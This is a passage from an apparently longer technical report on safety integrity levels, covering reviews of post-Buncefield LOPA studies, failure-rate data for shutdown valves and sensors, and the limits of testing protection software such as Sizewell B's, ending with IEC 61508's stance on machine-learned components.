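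Conditional modifiers should describe circumstances outside the safeguards, but some in these studies were questionable. Company G multiplied its estimated accident rate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, reducing it tenfold. The reviewers would have removed both modifiers. Training can make an operator less likely to miss an alarm, but that effect belongs in the operator's error rate, where the company would have to justify it. Company A counted its low staffing twice by using a probability of 0.1 that anyone would be near the tank, and then another 0.1 for the chance of a death on the grounds that few people work on the site.

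Some of the targets were hard to interpret. Company D had a single limit of one in a million a year for "all risks environmental, financial and safety", without defining whose risk it was or whether it covered one tank or all ten on the site. For one of the causes, the company divided the frequency by nine to get the figure for a single tank, but it did not divide the target in the same way. Company F expected one death and used a limit of 0.00003 a year, which seems to have come from company guidance for accidents that kill up to ten people. The reviewers suggested that a limit of one in a million a year, thirty times stricter, might suit a single death better.

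Company B's study was among the more careful ones, and it shows how much assumptions can matter. It concluded that the tank needed a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.0026, which is in SIL 2. The calculation relied partly on two vapour and liquid detectors that the company might install later. The chance of nobody noticing a spill was 0.019 with the detectors and 0.75 without them, because the only other check was an operator who walked round every two hours. The company also cut its estimated chance of ignition from 0.9 to 0.09, on the unsupported assumption that only a tenth of ignition sources would be strong enough.

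When Chambers and colleagues substituted values they considered more realistic, the calculated accident rate rose about twentyfold and the required PFD fell to 0.000125, which is in SIL 3. Both calculations used a target of one in a million a year. Elsewhere the study gives this tank's target as 0.0000006, which would put the reviewers' result in SIL 4. They settled on "at least" SIL 2 because they thought the company had probably overestimated how often its operators would make mistakes.

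One tank therefore produced three safety integrity levels, and each of the underlying PFDs looks precise enough to use as a purchasing specification. The uncertainty was in how often people and equipment fail at a particular site, and hardly anyone had records of this. Nobody disputed that a tank will overflow if petrol keeps coming in.

A sensitivity analysis, in which the team repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs, would have revealed the problem. Only one of the 15 studies included such an analysis, and it varied a single input.

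### What the companies decided to install

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement overfill function with a SIL rating. The appendix lists a SIL for 12, probably because it includes Company F, whose study recommended nothing but which later decided to install a SIL 2 system. Chambers and colleagues thought these recommendations "a good position to take" given the problems they had found.

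The recommendations often did not match the calculations. Company D calculated that it needed a PFD of 0.076, which is in SIL 1, but its consultant recommended 0.005, in SIL 2. The reviewers found this recommendation sensible and guessed that the reason might be the uncertain data or the ALARP test. At least five of the studies recommended SIL 2 although their printed figures required SIL 1 at most. Company G instead chose a lower level than its figures required, SIL 2 rather than SIL 3, though the reviewers thought some of its failure rates were too pessimistic.

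It looks as though many of the consultants did the calculation, didn't quite trust it, and added a margin based on judgement. That was reasonable, but it means the good outcome is weak evidence for the method. A consultant who recommended SIL 2 for every large petrol tank would have reached much the same result in most of these cases.

The regulators moved some way towards that position. In May 2008 the COMAH Competent Authority reported "fundamental errors" in how companies had calculated and assigned independent layers, and proposed the SIL 1 minimum that HSE's later guidance kept. The minimum limits the damage from an overoptimistic study, since a company can no longer use one to justify having no rated function.

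In Process Engineering's *Buncefield progress fuels debate* (2011), the consultant Andrew Fowler complained that years of work had produced little more than a requirement to fit a SIL-rated device, and that compliance with standards was replacing decisions based on risk. He added that a rated device can still fail, especially if someone reinstalls it badly after a test, as had happened at Buncefield. The UK Petroleum Industry Association, however, saw a significant improvement in overfill protection over the same period.

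Fowler's second point seems stronger to me than his first. If the choice of LOPA inputs can change a tank's required safety integrity level by two, setting a fixed minimum loses little real information about risk. But neither a fixed minimum nor a better LOPA would have corrected the missing padlock on the switch.

 

The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) reports that no major-hazard site has had an accident with serious environmental effects beyond its boundary in the past 13 years. That is a good record, but it cannot show how much LOPA contributed, because such accidents are rare in any case and the regulators changed a great deal besides the way companies choose a SIL.

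### The second review

HSE's guidance of December 2009 took account of the first review. The regulators then asked all 50 British sites with tanks of this kind for new studies. *A discussion of some common pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the studies the sites submitted.

The evidence had improved since 2006, when most companies supported a number by citing a single source and very few explained why it applied to their own site. Some of the later studies gave more support for their numbers, though the quality still varied widely, even within a single study. Where companies used HEART properly, the error rates looked reasonable. Others used the basic rate for a type of task without adjusting it for difficult conditions, which made their operators look more reliable than they were.

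Many of the earlier faults remained. Companies claimed credit for an alarm from the tank gauge when the failure of that gauge was the initiating cause. They counted low staffing twice. Some described an alarm layer as just a sensor and a siren, leaving out the person who responds and the means of stopping the flow. Others applied a manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level sensor to the whole gauging system, although the radar works reliably only if someone has set it up correctly. Company E had similarly used a figure of one failure in 112 years in the first review.

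In one study, two operators check each other. The first reads the level from the gauge, and the second confirms it by measuring the petrol in the tank directly. The company gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two figures to get a combined probability of one in a million. At fifty deliveries a year, that would mean one undetected mistake in 20,000 years. HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as very low for a single operator, and the multiplication assumes that the two operators' errors are independent. If the second operator went along with the first one's mistake one time in ten, the combined probability would be 0.0001, a hundred times higher.

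The regulators had asked each company to list who took part in its study and what they did. The lists included engineers, operators and safety managers, but no specialist in human error, even though human error was a factor in many of the causes and some of the protection layers. One engineer said that the error rates in his study were on record at his company and that the company had always used them, but he did not know where they had come from.

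Chambers and Pearson also warn against treating agreement between two sources as confirmation. Handbooks copy published failure rates from one another, so identical values may well have the same origin. They recommend using the site's own records if there are enough of them to be meaningful, and cautious values otherwise. Their paper does not count how many studies had each fault, so readers cannot measure the improvement between the two reviews.

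### What the reviewers could check

The best defence of LOPA is that it let the reviewers find these mistakes. Company B had written down its figures of 0.09 for ignition and 0.019 for an unnoticed spill, so someone who had never visited the site could object to each number, replace it and recalculate the SIL. If the company had only stated that its engineers considered the existing alarms adequate, the reviewers would have had little to correct.

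This depends on how much information a company provides and on whether the reader knows the field. Company F sent an annotated spreadsheet with no supporting documents, and the reviewers had trouble drawing firm conclusions from it. Company E's ignition probability of 0.08 was another of the offshore blowout figures, which only someone familiar with its source paper would notice.

Omissions are harder to catch than bad numbers. None of the first 15 studies explained how the team had searched for causes, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. The second review found studies that left out causes already known from experience to be among the most important. A reviewer working from documents would have been unlikely to spot the problem with tank 912, because the sheet would have listed an independent high-level switch, tested periodically, with an acceptable PFD.

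## An automatic shutdown function and the failure rates behind it

A LOPA sets a target PFD for a shutdown function. To check whether a particular function meets it, an engineer estimates the chance that some part has already failed, unnoticed, when the level gets too high. The calculation takes a few lines, but good failure rates are much harder to find.

The function described here could protect the petrol tank in the LOPA example. It consists of a level sensor, a logic unit (a small safety computer) and a valve on the incoming pipeline. The failure rates are illustrative.

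### From failure rates to a PFD

The logic unit can detect some failures, such as a sensor's signal going dead, and raise an alarm so that somebody can repair the sensor within days. The PFD comes mainly from dangerous failures that stay hidden until a technician tests the function or a real demand occurs. Engineers write λ for the rate of these undetected dangerous failures and τ for the time between proof tests.

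Suppose a technician has just tested the valve and found that it works. If failures occur at a steady rate λ, the chance that the valve has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance starts at zero after each test and rises in a nearly straight line to λτ just before the next one. A demand may come at any point in between, so the engineer takes the average:

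average PFD = (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt from 0 to τ = λτ/2

The function fails if the sensor, the logic unit or the valve fails. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show that an engineer can simply add the three PFDs if they are small and the parts fail independently. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the sum looks like this:

| Part | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | Average PFD | Share of total |
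|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.000001 | 0.0044 | 24% |
| Logic unit | 0.0000001 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| Valve | 0.000003 | 0.0131 | 73% |
| Whole function | 0.0000041 | 0.018 | |

A PFD of 0.018 is in SIL 1. The depot in the LOPA example needs 0.0018, so this function's PFD is ten times too high. Since the PFD is proportional to the test interval, the depot could close the gap by testing ten times a year. It could also improve the equipment. The table shows that it should start with the valve and that a better logic unit would make almost no difference.

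The rate for the logic unit covers only its hardware. A mistake in its program needs a different kind of evidence.

### A second valve and the causes it shares

Suppose the depot fits a second valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The pair's PFD is the average of this chance over the test interval, (λτ)²/3, which is 0.00023, compared with 0.0131 for one valve. Multiplying the two valves' average PFDs would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both valves are most likely to have failed late in the interval.

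That figure is too good to be true, because dirt, corrosion or a careless technician can disable both valves. To allow for common-cause failures, engineers use the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that disable its partner too. They treat these failures as if they came from one extra component that can defeat the pair by itself:

PFD of the pair = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With a β of 10%, independent failures contribute 0.00019 to the pair's PFD and common causes contribute 0.0013, or 88% of the 0.0015 total. The whole function now has a PFD of 0.0063, which is in the SIL 2 range.

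It still fails to meet the depot's target of 0.0018, and most of the remaining PFD comes from the single sensor. Adding a second sensor with the same β would bring the total to 0.0024. Testing everything twice a year would then bring it to 0.0011, which meets the target.

A company can install three sensors instead of two and shut the plant down when any two detect a high level. One faulty reading then can't stop production. The independent part of the PFD is (λτ)², three times that of a pair, because any of three pairs of sensors can fail. With the illustrative sensor and a β of 10%, the total is 0.0005, and common causes again account for 88% of it.

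The value of β therefore matters a great deal, but for years the petroleum industry relied mostly on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) worked with staff who knew the equipment to review about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5% in a 2013 industry handbook. Values for individual installations ranged from 5% to 40%.

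β remained uncertain. The team found 12 common-cause events involving 68 shutdown valves, and three ways of estimating β from those events gave 10%, 16% and 24%. Most shutdown valves of this kind work alone, so the team counted valves in different places that failed from the same cause at about the same time. Two valves in one pipe also share the same liquid and probably the same maintenance visit, so their β could well be higher.

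In the largest of these events, 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves failed to close because they were a type that opens when it loses power, installed where valves needed to close on losing power. A second valve of a different design might have prevented some of these failures, but not those where temperature changes altered the viscosity of the hydraulic oil, if both valves used the same oil.

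### Where the rates come from

The illustrative valve would fail about once in 38 years, so a depot that owns one cannot measure its failure rate. Even at a plant with 25 similar components, each with a rate of 0.000002 failures an hour, Lundteigen and Rausand would expect yearly tests to find a failure only about every second year. Companies therefore pool their failure records. Oil and gas companies do this through a common database in the OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data) project.

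The Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes a handbook of failure rates for safety equipment. The latest edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), uses records from 54 facilities, with more than three billion hours of operation for equipment above the sea surface. Equipment experts and plant staff classified some 30,000 maintenance notifications by hand. The records for logic units were still too limited, so the handbook relies heavily on expert judgement for them.

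IEC 61511 requires failure data to be credible, traceable, documented and justified, and to come from similar devices in a similar environment. The handbook's figures for level sensors show why similarity matters. The average rate across 542 sensors is 1.9 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. The rate is 0.7 for sensors that measure the upward force on a partly submerged body, which are often used in simple storage tanks, and 3.2 for sensors that infer the level from a pressure difference. Rates at individual facilities range from 1.1 to 7.2, though the highest is based on only two failures.

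The average sensor failure rate was 1.0 in the 2013 edition. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to more data and to the difficulty of measuring levels in complicated processes. An engineer who used the 2013 figure would have underestimated the failure rate of an average sensor by almost half.

Small choices in counting can also change a rate. The 0.7 for submerged-body sensors comes from three failures in 4.2 million hours, after the compilers removed seven common-cause or repeating failures at one facility. Including those seven would raise the rate to 2.4. The compilers had a reason, since one fault that nobody fixes properly can fill a record with repeats. But the gauge at Buncefield had that kind of fault, and an analyst who counted its 14 failures as one would have thought it far more reliable than it was. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System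 Calculations* (2021) discusses how to treat repeating failures as one of the difficulties of using field data.

The table below repeats the calculation for the two-valve function, changing one input at a time. The valve rate in the last row comes from the study by Hauge and colleagues, who recorded 279 undetected dangerous failures in 25.2 million valve-hours.

| Input changed | PFD of the function | SIL |
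|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0063 | 2 |
| β of 40%, the highest at any of the six installations | 0.0102 | 1 |
| Sensor rate of 1.9 per million hours, the 2021 average | 0.0103 | 1 |
| Valve rate of 11 per million hours, the average at the six installations | 0.012 | 1 |

With any one of these changes, the function no longer meets SIL 2, though with either of the first two it misses only narrowly. The valve failure rate may be an overestimate for a petrol tank. More than half of the failures were valves that closed too slowly, and some of those could still close in time on a tank with several minutes to spare.

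### Why certificates often look better than field records

Manufacturers also supply failure rates, often in a certificate that states which SIL a device is suitable for. Some of these rates come from warranty returns. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment and sells failure-rate predictions, considers such rates too optimistic for safety calculations. exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014) explains that manufacturers exclude many returned items as "customer abuse" or because they can find no fault. Manufacturers also don't know how many failed devices customers never sent back, or how many hours the devices ran.

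exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 6* compares figures for actuators, the devices that move valves. One certificate has dangerous failure rates of about 0.04 and 0.008 per million hours for different designs. A study of Dow's chemical plants found 0.21, which is 5 times the first figure and 26 times the second. The certificate did not say how anyone had arrived at its figures, and exida could only guess that they came from warranty returns.

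Certificates can also differ from field records because the two count different failures. According to Ottermo and colleagues, manufacturers' figures tend to leave out failures caused by faulty installation or operation, while the handbook includes them. A rate from field records therefore covers some systematic failures as well as random ones, which makes it a better guide to what a plant will experience. exida found that even among companies that keep their own records, different definitions of failure changed the rates by a factor of 2 to 20.

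exida's own method predicts the failure rate of a device from its design. Analysts list every component, estimate how often it fails in each possible way, and work out what each failure would do to the device. They use field data to correct the component rates. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, tested such predictions against records for three types of valve. One of the three works for exida. All the predictions fell within the range that the records supported, and the paper treats this as strong support for the method.

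This support is weaker than it sounds because the records contained only two failures. One set covered 60 gate valves that had run for a combined 1.05 million hours without a failure. Bukowski and colleagues calculate a 70% confidence interval for these valves of 0.155 to 1.85 failures per million hours, a twelvefold range. With yearly tests, the PFD would fall in SIL 3 at the low end of that range and in SIL 2 at the high end. Many quite different predictions would therefore have been consistent with the records.

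### How much evidence a rate needs

A short record can show few failures by luck, so safety standards prescribe the upper end of a confidence interval for the failure rate instead of the best estimate, as *Statistical Concepts and Data Requirements for Valid Failure Rate Estimation* (2023) explains. Ottermo and colleagues give an upper limit at 70% confidence beside their failure rates.

If devices fail at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 70% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, a company needs a failure-free record long enough that this chance is only 30%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.3 gives T ≈ 1.2/λ.

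For the illustrative valve, that means about 400,000 hours without a failure, which a company could get by watching 46 valves for a year. The logic unit would need 12 million hours, or nearly 1,400 units watched for a year. If any of the valves or logic units fail, the record for that device must be longer.

The confidence limit accounts only for random variation in the failure data. A million hours of operation in a clean, heated building give a precise failure rate for those conditions, but the limit stays the same when someone applies that rate to an offshore platform.

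### Guards against optimistic numbers

The standards also set requirements beyond the calculated failure probability. If a vendor's figures for a single sensor, logic unit and valve add up to 0.2 failures per million hours, the function would have a PFD of 0.0009 with yearly tests, which is within the SIL 3 range. It would still not comply with IEC 61511, because a SIL 3 function must keep working with one faulty component.

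The redundancy rule protects against bad data as well as broken parts. If the true failure rate is ten times the vendor's figure, the single-channel function has a PFD of 0.009, near the bottom of SIL 2. At that rate, a fully duplicated function with a β of 10% would have a PFD of 0.00096 and still barely meet SIL 3. The rule offers much less protection if β is 40%, and none if both valves are the same unsuitable model.

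Proof tests also guard against failure, but only from the faults they can reveal. In HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Between shutdowns, technicians can check that the valve isn't stuck by moving it partway, which doesn't stop the flow. Doing this every three months more than halves the PFD, to 0.015.

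Doing it every hour would only reduce the PFD to 0.014. The partial test cannot show whether the valve closes fully, and the faults it misses remain hidden for up to four years. An engineer can include these faults by splitting the failure rate in two. If the test finds a fraction c of the hidden failures, and a complete test follows every T years, then:

PFD = c × λτ/2 + (1 − c) × λT/2

The demand rate also has to be low enough for the less frequent test. In this example, HSE wants demands to occur considerably less often than once every four years, however often technicians do the partial test.

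Repairs can undo much of the benefit of redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of components that each fail at a rate of once per million hours, are tested yearly and take a month to repair. Hidden independent failures give the pair a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000026. If staff disconnect both components to repair one while the plant keeps running, the repair adds 0.0015 to the PFD, 57 times as much. If they leave the working component connected, the repair adds only about 0.00004.

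Once the plant is running, IEC 61511 requires the company to compare the failure and demand rates it observes with those it assumed. In the depot's LOPA, the shutdown function faces 0.11 demands a year, or about one every nine years. If two demands came in the first two years, the depot should suspect that this estimate is too low, because the chance of two so soon at that rate is only about 2%.

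Drawing a clear conclusion from failure counts takes longer. A site with ten of the illustrative valves would expect 1.3 failures in five years. Three or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time, and four or more about 4% of the time. Hauge and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing whole groups of similar equipment, ideally once a year. Each review covers 300 to 600 maintenance notifications at an average facility, and the result may justify testing more or less often. The reviews also found many common-cause failures that nobody had recognised, even where the same fault had recurred in successive tests.

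Finally, the company has to review any modification to the function before making it, because a change can introduce a fault that the old failure records don't cover. At one of the Norwegian facilities, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. Staff had recently overhauled and flushed the hydraulic unit that powered them all, and had probably left air in the lines. Elsewhere in the reviews, the team found two valves that failed to close because someone had mounted parts wrongly while modifying their controls.

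### What the formula assumes

The formula λτ/2 assumes that the failure rate is constant. A worn valve may fail more often than its record suggests, and so may a new one. Hauge and colleagues describe six valves that began to deteriorate at once because their design did not suit the job. The formula also assumes that each test leaves the equipment as good as new, which was not true of the switch at Buncefield after a technician left off the padlock.

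Using a pooled failure rate also means assuming that many similar devices exist and that their records apply to this one. This is reasonable for a common pressure sensor, but a new design has no such record. exida points out that manufacturers often replace a product before anyone has collected enough data to estimate its failure rate.

Averaging over the test interval assumes that failures are independent of when demands occur. Cold weather can violate this assumption if it freezes the shutdown valve and also causes the upset that the valve should stop. An attacker who waits until a safeguard is down also violates the assumption, which is one reason to doubt that the formula applies to AI safeguards.

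The tests must also resemble real demands. On one Norwegian facility, all ten emergency valves on the pipes connecting the installation to its subsea pipelines closed properly at normal operating pressure. They also had to close at very low pressure, which might follow a leak, but damaged gaskets and springs prevented this. An engineer who relied on tests at normal pressure would have recorded ten working valves and calculated a low PFD, although the chance of failure in a low-pressure emergency was close to 1.

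## The Sizewell B reactor protection software and the limits of testing

Engineers can work out a valve's PFD from pooled failure records. A new protection program usually has no failures on record, because software does not wear out and programmers correct any fault that testers find. Engineers still have to estimate the chance that it will fail on the next demand.

Testing also reveals less about a program than about a valve. A valve that closes at 10 bar and at 14 bar will almost certainly close at 12, but a program that handles readings of 10 and 14 correctly may still fail at 12, because a faulty line of code may apply only to that reading. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, 1997) treats this discontinuity as the main difference between computers and conventional equipment.

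Britain's nuclear industry had to deal with the problem at Sizewell B, a power station on the Suffolk coast that started up in 1995. Its reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if any of them reaches a dangerous level.

### The claim for Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two protection systems, a primary one that runs on computers and a secondary one made of simple hardware with no software. The energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

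That division follows LOPA logic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator tolerates one unprotected fault in ten million years. A pump failure that happens once a year then requires a PFD of 10⁻⁷, which takes both systems. A burst pipe that happens once in 10,000 years requires a PFD of only 10⁻³, which the primary system can provide alone.

The real target for the two systems together was also 10⁻⁷, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. This was typically the product of 0.001 for the primary system and 0.0001 for the secondary. The primary system acts when any two of its four channels signal that it should. This protects against broken parts, but a fault in the channels' shared software can make all four fail at once.

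Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister's statement that the regulator's inspectors would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe enough. ONR still expects a safety case to have two parts. The supplier must show "production excellence", which covers how it specified, wrote and tested the software. People independent of the supplier then examine the finished product, preferably with different methods.

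At Sizewell B these methods included MALPAS, a tool that analyses a program's code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes its retrospective use there. If the independent checks turn up many faults, ONR requires the operator to correct them, find out why the supplier missed them, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

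The final version of the software also went through 5,000 simulated demands. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that these tests supported the claimed PFD of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a program fails on a fraction q of demands, the chance that it passes N independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)^N. To claim with 99% confidence that the PFD is no higher than q, a tester needs enough tests that a program with a PFD of q would pass them all only 1% of the time:

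(1 − q)^N = 0.01, so N = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 4.6/q

For a PFD of 0.001 this gives about 4,600 tests. The 5,000 tests at Sizewell B therefore support a slightly better figure, 0.00092. The same formula gives the other entries in this table:

| PFD to support | Failure-free tests at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
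| 0.0000001 | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |

The last row is the combined target for the two systems at Sizewell B. If each test took a minute, 46 million tests would take nearly 88 years.

ONR wants 95 to 99% confidence when it judges whether a system is acceptable, but it accepts the value at 50% confidence as a best estimate in models of a whole station's risk. A program that has passed 7,000 tests could therefore appear in the risk model with a PFD of 0.0001, while the same tests support only 0.00066 at 99% confidence.

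A supplier who expects to pass needs software much better than the claim. A program with a true PFD of 0.0005, twice as good as a claim of 0.001, would pass all 4,603 tests only one time in ten. A program with a 90% chance of passing must have a true PFD of about 0.000023, 44 times better than the claim. If a test fails, Bishop and Povyakalo expect the programmers to correct the fault and the testers to restart the count from zero.

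### When the arithmetic applies

IEC 61508 sets three conditions for this calculation. The tests must cover the same mix of situations as real demands, no test may affect the result of another, and the testers must notice every failure. These conditions are easier to meet for reactor protection software than for most other software.

To get the mix of demands right, engineers list the events that can cause a demand, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs. They then simulate how temperatures, pressures and flows would change after each event. Kuball (2024), in slides for the energy company EDF, describes drawing tests at random from a probabilistic model of this kind.

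The tests can be independent because operators reset the protection system after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state. The results are easy to judge because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. ONR warns that building something to judge each test can be difficult when the right answer is less obvious. Its guide also limits the method to systems that respond to demands, which excludes software in continuous operation, such as a controller.

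The mix of conditions is the hardest part to verify. Suppose a program fails on every demand that follows one kind of event, and the engineers believe that this event causes one demand in 10,000. If 5,000 random tests are generated using that estimate, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes the event. Missing it would do little harm if the estimate were right, because the fault would add only 0.0001 to the PFD. But if the event actually causes one demand in 100, the true PFD is at least 0.01, ten times the claim, even though the program may have passed every test.

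Testing the rare events more often would help find such faults, but the formula would then need a correction for the changed mix to give a PFD. A tester may therefore need one set of tests to find faults and another to support the PFD.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that aviation standards require failure rates as low as one per billion hours for the most critical functions. By the same reasoning, supporting that rate at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need five centuries, and each would need its own realistic inputs.

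Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined statistical models that project how failures will become less frequent as programmers remove faults, and found that these models still need an impractical amount of testing. Debugging first removes the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults may take years to appear. SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, likewise warns of strongly diminishing returns when programmers wait for tests to reveal faults.

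In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a failure-free run can justify. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving the next 1,000. To conclude from the same run that the program fails only once in a billion hours, the observer must already have had very strong reasons to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including good development practice, mathematical proof and experience with similar products, and concluded that even together they could not support such a claim.

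This argument concerns only what anyone can show before a system goes into service, so some aircraft software may still be that reliable. The 1997 committee noted that computers had a good record in safety-critical work, but that the operating experience fell far short of proving any of these systems free of dangerous design faults. It recommended that safety cases not depend on reliability beyond the "quite modest" levels that people can demonstrate.

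ONR follows this advice by ruling out, with current techniques, any claim of a PFD below 0.0001 for a single computer-based safety system, although the guide allows for a better case in future. This limit is the least demanding end of the SIL 4 band, so nobody can currently claim the rest of the band for such a system. Other countries have asked for more from the shutdown function as a whole. STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, quotes a national requirement that a reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Demonstrating this at 99% confidence would take 460,000 failure-free tests.

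### Two programs that fail together

If two teams write different programs for the same job, and each program has a PFD of 0.001, multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail on the same demand. The multiplication is valid only if one program's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and the average failure rate was below one in 1,000. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as independence would predict.

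A likely explanation is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Bishop and Povyakalo add that a faulty specification can lead different teams to make the same mistake. The programs in the experiment were small and written by students, so the factor of ten may not hold for a reactor. But the experiment does show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities.

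Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what someone can claim without assuming independence. In the worst case consistent with the tests, both programs fail on exactly the same demands, so the tests on each count as tests for the same fault. Their bound for two programs that back each other up is:

PFD of the pair ≤ ln(100)/(N₁ + N₂) at 99% confidence

If each program passes 4,600 tests, the bound is 0.0005, which is 500 times higher than the 0.000001 obtained by multiplying the two separate claims. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and adding a second program will often reduce failures by more than it implies. But proving a figure of 0.000001 by testing would take about 4.6 million tests on the pair, which is the work that multiplying was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to using diverse programs to reach very low failure rates.

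The 1997 committee accepted that diverse software may bring benefits, but found claims of extreme reliability based on complete independence "not believable". *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide from the regulator ONR, called it an open question whether anyone could show that two complex computer systems were independent, and the 2023 edition repeats this. Where a reactor needs a PFD below 0.0001, ONR expects one of the two systems to be simple hardware, though it will consider two diverse computer systems as a special case.

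The secondary system at Sizewell B mattered so much because it has no software, so it cannot share a programming fault with the primary system. Both systems could still share a wrong assumption about how the reactor behaves, and nobody could run the 46 million tests needed to rule this out. The combined figure of 10⁻⁷ therefore depends on an engineering argument about how different the two systems are.

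ONR is also wary of combining small claims of risk reduction. Several ordinary control systems might each be credited with making an accident three times less likely, which together would make demands on the protection system look rare. A single software fault could affect them all, so inspectors normally limit the combined credit to a factor of about ten. HSE places similar limits on alarms and shared control systems in a LOPA.

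### Development rules in place of a measured rate

Testing supports only modest claims, so the development rules in IEC 61508 matter most for software. Part 3 of the standard lists techniques for specifying, designing, coding and checking a program, and rates how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL.

ONR's advice on analysing code is similarly graded by the importance of the safety system. A design review may be enough for the least important systems. For more important ones, analysts should also trace how control and data pass through the program. For the most important, they should add formal inspections, checks at the boundaries of each input's range, and a search for errors that would appear when the program runs.

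The regulator then decides what PFD this work can support:

| Class of system | Techniques expected, by SIL | PFD normally accepted | Lowest PFD allowed with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A team that follows the SIL 2 list therefore normally gets credit for 0.01, the weakest figure in the SIL 2 band.

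In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the British safety consultant Felix Redmill objected that following the techniques for a SIL does not show that the product achieves the failure rate attached to that SIL. For example, the team that wrongly set the heated vessel's pressure limit at 12 bar had followed every rule. Its mistake was in the requirements, and the 1997 committee thought that such errors generally had the most serious effects.

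Other standards don't tie careful development work to a failure rate. Lohn quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C, which warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. A standard can still require more careful work for more dangerous functions.

Defenders of graded development reply that testing the finished program is not enough either. A group of nuclear regulators takes this view in a common position published by ONR, because how a team specifies, designs and codes a system strongly affects the result. Careful development can also prevent faults in situations that no tester thought to simulate. ONR's scheme requires both sound evidence about the development process and independent checks of the product.

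Good evidence about how a program was developed can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a program either has a PFD of 0.001 or practically never fails. An assessor who considers these equally likely needs about 4,600 failure-free tests before the chance that the PFD is 0.001 falls to 1%. An assessor who has seen excellent development work and starts out 90% sure that the program practically never fails needs about 2,400 tests, almost 50% fewer.

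Redmill's objection applies to the 90% figure. The assessor must judge how often teams that work this carefully produce a program that practically never fails, and cannot get that frequency from the list of techniques. His criticism seems right about the numbers, but it does not show that the techniques are useless. ONR's practice of giving only modest credit and asking for independent checks is a sensible response.

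### Machine-learned components

A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so inspecting its code reveals little about what it will do. This removes much of the evidence that graded development is supposed to provide.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, explain that AI can make it harder to achieve several properties the standard calls for, including predictable behaviour, simplicity and a testable design. They interpret the entry as a practical ban in many critical systems, and note that related standards for trains, machinery and nuclear plants contain similar guidance.

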